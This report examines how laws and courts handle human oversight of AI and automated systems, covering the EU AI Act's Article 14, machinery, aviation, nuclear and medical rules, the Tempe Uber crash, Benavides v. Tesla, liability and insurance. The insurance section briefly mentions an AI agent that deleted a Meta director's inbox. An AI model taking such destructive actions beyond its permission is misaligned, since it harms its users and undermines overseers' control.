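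Paragraph 3 requires the measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. For example, the provider of a CT tool might design it to show the whole scan beside the flagged regions and also tell hospitals to have a radiologist confirm each flag.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

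- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only requirement in Article 14 that puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. It does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

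Paragraph 4 covers three of the six conditions an operator has to meet to prevent harm: noticing a problem, understanding it and having a control that works. Article 26 adds some of the rest by obliging deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Neither provision mentions time to act or a source of information independent of the machine, and neither limits how many systems one person may oversee.

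Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The preamble to the Omnibus, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities.

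Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the duties apply to listed systems already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model counts as on the market once a single unit is, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a scan-reading tool to a private clinic before August 2028 can keep selling identical copies to private clinics without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design.

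Article 14 will not apply directly to most transport either. The Act lists EU laws on cars, trains, marine equipment and aircraft separately, and only a few of its provisions apply to AI in those products. Article 14 is not among them, but the sector laws are to include corresponding requirements later. For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the less noticed parts of the Omnibus, reproduces seven amendments that require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. For products that stay directly under the Act, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit requirements because sector law already gives equal protection. Those requirements may include Article 14.

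### Awareness of automation bias

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier know of no EU law before the AI Act that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The Act mentions only one, automation bias, and they show that the drafting history does little to explain why. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective and that people lose chances to practise their skills. The final preamble omits this warning.

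Point (b) requires the provider to make awareness possible, but it does not require anyone to reduce the number of errors that overseers let through. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. A radiologist could read that paragraph and still accept a false alarm at the end of a long shift.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to automation bias, but Article 26 does not mention the bias. They think it is plausible to read the two articles together, so that a deployer such as a hospital would share the duty to the extent that it controls the causes.

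Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong decision rarely proves bias, since the same person might have made the same mistake without the machine. Experts could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. If a doctor had approved hundreds of flags within two seconds each, for example, it would be reasonable to doubt that the doctor had looked at the scans. Laux and Ruschemeier add that in some fields, such as hiring, people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. This problem should be smaller in medicine, where a later scan can often show whether there was a bleed.

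A provider might also overcorrect, for instance by showing so many doubts that users reject good advice. This would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Article 14 has no matching warning about people who trust a machine too little.

Laux and Ruschemeier base their answer on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. They argue that if awareness alone does not make oversight effective, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures that research supports. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of that research. They also accept that the weak wording may reflect unsettled science. Their interpretation is reasonable but not settled law, and a provider who adds only a warning can still claim to have followed the literal wording of point (b).

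### The EU Machinery Regulation

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must be safe without constant help from its supervisor. The regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

Annex III of the regulation, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2026), defines a self-driving machine, such as a quarry loader, as one whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. The machine must run in an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is off.

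The supervisor can only stop the loader, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. The control system must still perform the safety functions by itself when the supervisor gives an order, so a supervisor who orders the loader forward by mistake should not be able to run somebody over.

Other clauses in the annex also limit how far a manufacturer can rely on people:

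- Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Emergency stop devices must back up other safeguards, not replace them.
- Designers must take account of a list of ergonomic principles, one of which is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".
- If a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, it must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.

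The clause on lengthy concentration comes close to ruling out what many people want an operator to do, which is to watch a reliable machine for hours in case it fails. The regulation does not ban such work outright, since it requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress only as far as possible.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including those on human oversight, to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls the change concerning, because AI increasingly performs safety functions that mechanical guards or human judgement used to provide. EUROGIP describes it as a reorganisation whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes. If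 the Commission meets its deadline, machinery workers should lose little in the meantime, because Article 14 would not have applied to AI in products before that date.

### Britain's goal-setting law

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, and it does not specify a human operator. The Act therefore applies whatever technology an employer uses, as HSE says in its statement on AI. An employer whose AI affects workplace safety must assess the risks and put controls in place to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE wants AI risk eventually to be managed like any other risk. In the statement, it does not ask for a person to approve, watch or take over from an AI system.

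An employer may still need an operator under this law. British courts have long read "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Suppose a chemical company wants to leave its AI-controlled reactor unattended at night. If a night operator would remove a substantial risk with moderate expense and effort, the company needs either the operator or another control that reduces the risk as much. An independent trip with its own sensor might be enough.

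This flexibility leaves companies unsure how much evidence is enough. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) reports on a roundtable held by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. Participants said that Britain had no regulatory framework to help them judge whether a particular AI product was safe for controlling a plant. The legal duty existed, but there was no agreed benchmark for meeting it. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI and research into how relying on AI affects human performance in hazardous industries. The guidance was not in the version of HSE's statement that was online at the end of 2025.

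### Aircraft, ships, reactors, scans and cars

EU rules require at least two pilots for commercial flights by jet airliners, and by larger turboprops flying at night or on instruments. Aircraft makers had proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots, so the rule stands. The risks included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, or making mistakes with no colleague there to catch them, and the resting pilot being groggy when called back. The second pilot is there largely to check and replace the first, so the rule reflects the limits of a single human as much as those of automation.

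Shipping rules are moving away from requiring people on board. The main safety treaty requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned". In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, agreed as a principle for its code on autonomous cargo ships that every ship must have a human master responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy, but that the master need not always be aboard. The main reason for requiring a master is that maritime law gives the master duties that somebody has to be able to carry out. Under the timetable the IMO set in 2025, a voluntary code is due to be adopted in May 2026, and a mandatory version is to follow in 2032.

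American nuclear law has one of the strictest presence rules. A licensed operator must be "present at the controls at all times" while a reactor is operating. Using other equipment that could affect the reactor's power requires that operator's knowledge and consent, which puts a human in the loop for those actions. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which operators misread the state of the reactor and shut off emergency cooling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required larger and better-qualified crews. It has since accepted smaller crews where a company could justify them. It approved a plan by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, for three operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, based on analysis and simulator tests. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the staffing rules may change.

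In medicine, the requirement depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for software that moves urgent scans up the queue, for example because of a suspected bleed in the brain. By definition, such software does not remove any scan from the queue, and the usual reading by a clinician remains the default for every patient. This way, if the software misses a bleed, a doctor still reads the scan in its ordinary turn. A company that wants its software to replace the doctor's reading has to apply under a different category and provide more evidence.

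For cars, UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 in the countries that apply it, covers Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorway-type roads. Because these systems work only under limited conditions, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds for a response before it begins to bring the car to a stop by itself. The regulation also includes an outcome test, which requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have avoided.

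### What regulators accept instead of an operator

Regulators accepted driverless metros long before modern AI. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983. French law requires a new guided transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, so the operator has to show how equipment or remote staff will perform each of the driver's safety tasks. Platform doors, for example, can keep people off the track so that a driver doesn't have to watch for them. These railways have an advantage over most uses of AI because fences and platform doors prevent many of the situations that a driver would have to recognise.

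A robotaxi has no such track. When California opened its roads to fully driverless cars in 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked manufacturers to certify that they had tested the vehicle under the conditions where it would operate and were satisfied from the results that it was safe. They also needed a communication link to a remote operator, so a human still had a role. Much of this evidence came from the manufacturers. In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information. With no driver in the car, the regulator's main protection was its power to withdraw permission, which depended on honest reporting by the company.

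Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle may qualify without anyone on board who could take over, but a licensed company must then oversee its journeys. The government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so the level of evidence that regulators will accept is still uncertain.

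The FDA asked for a clinical trial when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. It missed about one case in eight, a rate the FDA accepted. Screening for a slowly developing disease is a favourable case for software that works without a clinician, because a later check may still catch what the first one missed, whereas a bleed in the brain cannot wait for a later check.

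In these cases the company had to provide evidence about the machine's performance, or about a replacement for each human task. Rules that require an operator rarely require similar evidence about the person. The FDA knew how often the eye-screening software missed disease, but Article 14 does not require a hospital to find out how often its radiologists miss a CT tool's errors.

### How a nominal human escapes a rule

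If a rule applies only when no human is involved, a company can avoid it by adding one. Suppose a law requires an expensive validation study for fully automated decisions but not for decisions that a person approves. A company making 600 decisions a day could have a clerk spend ten seconds on each, which takes 100 minutes. Even if the clerk never rejects anything, and the decisions are therefore no safer, the company no longer needs the study. A quicker review also costs less in wages, so the company has a reason to keep it superficial.

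In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to mean describing a system as having a human in the loop to make it look good, much like greenwashing with environmental claims. They point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, whose special protections cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing". Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often companies engage in humanwashing. It cites the legal scholar Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The incentive to claim human involvement is real, but its effect on safety-critical work is less well documented.

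California does not require an autonomous vehicle permit for Level 2 systems, because a human is legally driving. A car that steers itself through city traffic may therefore need no permit, as long as its maker calls the system driver assistance and tells the driver to pay attention. The exemption depends on the role the design assigns to the driver and requires no evidence that drivers perform it, though many do pay attention and prevent crashes.

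American law draws a similar boundary for medical software. Some software that gives doctors recommendations is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is meant to let them independently review the basis for its advice and not rely primarily on it. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images, such as CT tools, from this exemption. For other software, the legal test concerns how much doctors could review, though a doctor with 20 patients waiting may review much less. In 2022 guidance that has since been revised, the FDA cited automation bias and said that software for time-critical decisions did not qualify for the exemption.

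The AI Act has its own exception for the listed uses. A system can avoid high-risk status if, for instance, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether the exception applies before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the user may defer to the system anyway, and that Article 14's warning about automation bias would not apply because the article covers only high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, providers must still document and register their assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. The exception does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

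Courts can look at what the human contributed when deciding whether a decision was automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The lender's staff formally made the lending decision, but the court held that producing the score could count as an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. A safety regulator could apply the same test by asking how often an operator changed what the machine did, and whether the operator was right.

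## Who is liable when a supervised AI system causes harm?

The person supervising an AI system, their employer and the system's manufacturer can all be liable for the same accident. How much each pays depends on the country, on the fault a court finds in each, and often on who was hurt. Having a human supervisor seldom frees the employer or manufacturer from liability, but it changes what an injured person must prove and lets the manufacturer argue that the supervisor was at fault.

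### Three routes to compensation

Suppose an AI controller lets a reactor overheat, the operator misses the alarm, and escaping gas injures a neighbour. The neighbour could sue the operator for negligence, but would have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent operator, and so caused the injury.

Few operators could pay the damages for a serious injury, so the neighbour would probably sue the employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of staff in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The neighbour could also claim that the employer was itself negligent, for example by giving one person too many reactors to watch.

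The third route is a product liability claim against the maker of the controller. In Britain and the EU, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. American rules vary by state, and claimants often argue that a safer design was available or that the warnings were inadequate. A defect in a learned system is hard to prove without a complete specification. The neighbour would need experts, and probably the maker's data.

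Human supervision tends to shift legal claims from the AI system's maker to the supervisor's employer. Suppose an AI controller runs a plant's reactor, the operator misses an alarm, and a neighbour is harmed. The neighbour's case against the company is simpler than if the reactor had run unattended, because the plant's records will probably show when the alarm sounded and what the operator did. Without an operator, the neighbour would have to show that the controller was defective or that the company was careless to leave it unsupervised. The maker can also argue that it sold the controller for supervised use and that the operator's lapse was the real cause. To hold the maker liable, the neighbour would then have to show that it should have expected such lapses and designed for them.

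The rules for dividing fault then determine who bears the loss. Suppose a jury puts the loss at $1 million and finds a driver 67% responsible and the car's maker 33%. In England, the victim can generally collect the whole sum from either, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other. In Florida, each defendant usually pays only its own share, so a victim who can't collect from the driver gets only $330,000 from the maker.

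### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

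| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
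| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

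Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second in an emergency that called for hard braking. During that second, the car could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert. If the car could still avoid the collision after the wait, it braked up to a set limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

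The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

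While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

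The investigators also criticised Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Their occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

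The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings did not settle anyone's liability, because the NTSB does not assign legal fault and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages claims.

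Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*), so no civil court had to divide the fault. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on criminal charges to another county. The prosecutor there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons in her letter. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and returned the case to the first office.

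That office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

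### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

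McGee settled the claims against him, and the case against Tesla went to trial. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla replied that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash.

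In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share a little over $42 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders. If McGee had been the injured plaintiff, he would have received nothing in most states, because he was mostly at fault. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury assigned Tesla no blame.

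Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that it had given extensive warnings. It also argued that Florida law would cap the punitive damages at about $127 million, three times the compensation awarded against it. Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026).

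The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side responds that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's image had misled him and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

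Business groups have sided with Tesla. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

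More than four-fifths of the award is punitive, so the appeals court could cut most of it and still accept that the car was defective. The finding of a defect probably matters more to other makers of supervised systems than the size of the award. If that finding is upheld, a maker can't assume that an inattentive supervisor will take all the blame.

### Elish's argument about misplaced blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the operator absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

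One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought it was shut, and much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves with instruments that gave conflicting readings. They stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

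The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's argument. Uber made the decisions about braking, staffing and supervision, yet the only person convicted was the employee in the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, also asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. But Vasquez had more control than the operator in Elish's argument. She had a clear view and enough time to brake, and she was breaking a rule she knew about. It is fairer to say that she was careless, and that Uber had already caught 18 other people being careless in the same job.

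A defender of human oversight can reply that a named operator gives victims someone to sue. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines, whose behaviour their makers can't fully predict. If a reactor run by AI without an operator harmed a neighbour, the neighbour might be unable to prove that the system was defective or that anyone was careless. If an operator had missed an alarm, the neighbour could base a claim on that mistake, and vicarious liability would let them sue the operator's employer, a company that can pay.

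An employer that is liable for its operators' mistakes can save money by training them, letting them rest and giving them fewer screens to watch. After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber put a second employee back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes also followed a suspension by Arizona's governor and a federal investigation, so they can't be credited to liability alone.

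Both replies apply only when the operator has an employer. The owner of a partly automated car has no employer, so if the owner alone is legally responsible, the maker saves money by relying on the owner's attention. The replies are also better arguments for compensation than for prosecution. Herzberg's family could recover damages from Uber without Vasquez being convicted. Prosecutors have to prove an offence against each defendant separately, which is much easier when the defendant is one person who was looking at a phone than when it is a company that made a series of doubtful decisions.

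### Britain's vehicle acts

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to spare crash victims a dispute over fault. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who don't have to prove a defect or a careless driver. The insurer can then recover its money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This leaves the hard technical dispute to the insurer, which has the money and expertise to pursue it.

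A bystander's compensation therefore does not depend on whether the person in the driver's seat should have intervened. That person can also claim for their own injuries. The main exception is that they get nothing under the Act if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was inappropriate. This exception does not cover a later failure to notice that something was going wrong.

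The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in the driver's seat while an authorised feature drives. The user-in-charge is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself and does not have to watch the road. If the car issues a transition demand, the user must take over within a set period. Once that period ends, they have a driver's responsibilities again, even if they have not taken over. They remain responsible throughout for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

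The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended this scheme in 2022 because they thought the law should not expect people to monitor a self-driving car passively and spot dangers it had missed. The 2024 Act puts more responsibility on the company that obtains authorisation for the car. That company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, and senior managers can be personally liable.

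Neither Act would have protected Vasquez, because the British reforms remove blame only from people who no longer have to supervise the vehicle. Immunity under the 2024 Act requires an authorised vehicle, and a safety driver is there because nobody has yet authorised the system to drive unsupervised. A driver using a Level 2 system like Autopilot is also outside both schemes, because that system needs constant monitoring. Both kinds of driver can still be liable under the ordinary law of negligence, and compulsory motor insurance normally pays their victims.

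### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has made it easier to sue the maker of an AI system. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury and some damage to property and data.

Several changes address the difficulty of proving a defect in a learned system:

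- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely.

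The presumption about safety requirements could strengthen Article 14 of the AI Act. Once that article applies, a patient harmed by a CT tool could argue that the tool's screen made effective oversight impossible, so the court should presume the tool was defective. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

The directive does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim when a defect and a third party's act or omission, such as an operator's failure to intervene, together cause the damage. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the third party afterwards. If the operator who failed to intervene is also the person injured, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

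Under the directive, the victims in Benavides could in principle have claimed their entire loss from Tesla, even though McGee bore 67% of the fault, because he was a third party. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so on the jury's figures Tesla would have owed about $129 million instead of $243 million.

| Law | Who compensates a bystander | Effect of a human's failure to intervene |
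|---|---|---|
| Florida law, as in Benavides | Each party at fault, for its own share | Can reduce what the maker pays |
| Britain's 2018 Act | The vehicle's insurer | None while the car is driving itself |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Leaves this to the 2018 Act | No driving offence unless a transition demand has run out |
| EU directive | The maker, in full, if the product was defective | None if the human is a third party; can reduce an injured user's own claim |

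Under the directive, makers can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. Telling users to supervise the product may protect makers less, since warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, according to the directive's preamble.

The directive does not cover claims that an operator, hospital or other user was negligent. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs these claims.

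### Doctors who follow or override AI

A doctor is not automatically negligent for following a wrong AI recommendation or overriding a correct one. Courts compare the doctor with a reasonably competent colleague. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. A radiologist therefore needs a sound reason for accepting or dismissing a CT tool's flag.

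In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen examined when doctors who use AI are liable under American law. They considered whether the AI recommends standard or unusual care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. Four of the eight combinations harm the patient, and the doctor is likely to be liable in two of them: when the AI correctly recommends standard care and the doctor rejects it, and when the AI wrongly recommends unusual care and the doctor follows it. A doctor who gives standard care is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something better. Price and colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of its potential benefit.

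Jurors may judge doctors who use AI differently than the law does. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in 2021 with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, although the law usually treats that choice as safest.

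In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Participants judged short written cases individually, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating, and real claims often settle before reaching a jury. Still, both experiments suggest that disagreeing with the AI is legally risky.

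This gives doctors a legal incentive, on top of automation bias, to accept a doubtful flag or at least order another test. A radiologist who dismisses a flag leaves a record of the disagreement, and a jury will see that record only if the AI was right. The jury may never hear about the many false alarms that the same radiologist correctly dismissed. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, participants who learned how often the tool raised false alarms were more lenient, most clearly in the brain bleed case.

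The patient may also have a claim against the software's maker, or against the hospital if it was careless in choosing or installing the tool. American makers of drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, which moves some claims from the maker to the doctor. Under the new EU directive, the maker of defective software owes the patient full compensation even if the doctor should have caught the error.

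## Why do insurers ask for human oversight?

Insurers ask for human oversight because they have few past claims to help them price coverage for autonomous AI, and because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. A person who checks the AI's work can catch an error before it leads to a claim. Insurers seem to ask for oversight more through application questions than through policy conditions. One of the new AI exclusions applies even to work that a person approved.

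### What makes a risk insurable

Autonomous AI makes it harder to meet three conditions that insurance depends on. To set a premium, an insurer needs a loss history, a record of how often similar customers have made claims. Claims must not all come in the same year, because the customers who have no accident pay for those who do. And customers must still have a reason to take care once they are insured.

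Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies' AI systems for a year and pays three claims. The observed claim rate is 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.88%, and the highest rate would justify a premium 14 times the lowest. More years of data would normally narrow the range, but AI changes too fast for that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from a much less capable product.

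Insurers also learn less from each claim involving an AI agent. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because such agents leave a thin audit trail and do not behave the same way every time.

Insurance can weaken a customer's reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a reviewer costs a company $80,000 a year and prevents $150,000 a year in expected losses. An uninsured company should hire the reviewer. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on the reviewer saves $80,000 by not hiring one. If the policy covered only 40% of each loss, the reviewer would spare the company $90,000 in expected losses and would again be worth hiring. An insurer can also lower the premium for companies that have a reviewer, but then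 it has to check that the reviewer exists and does the job.

### When one fault hits every policy

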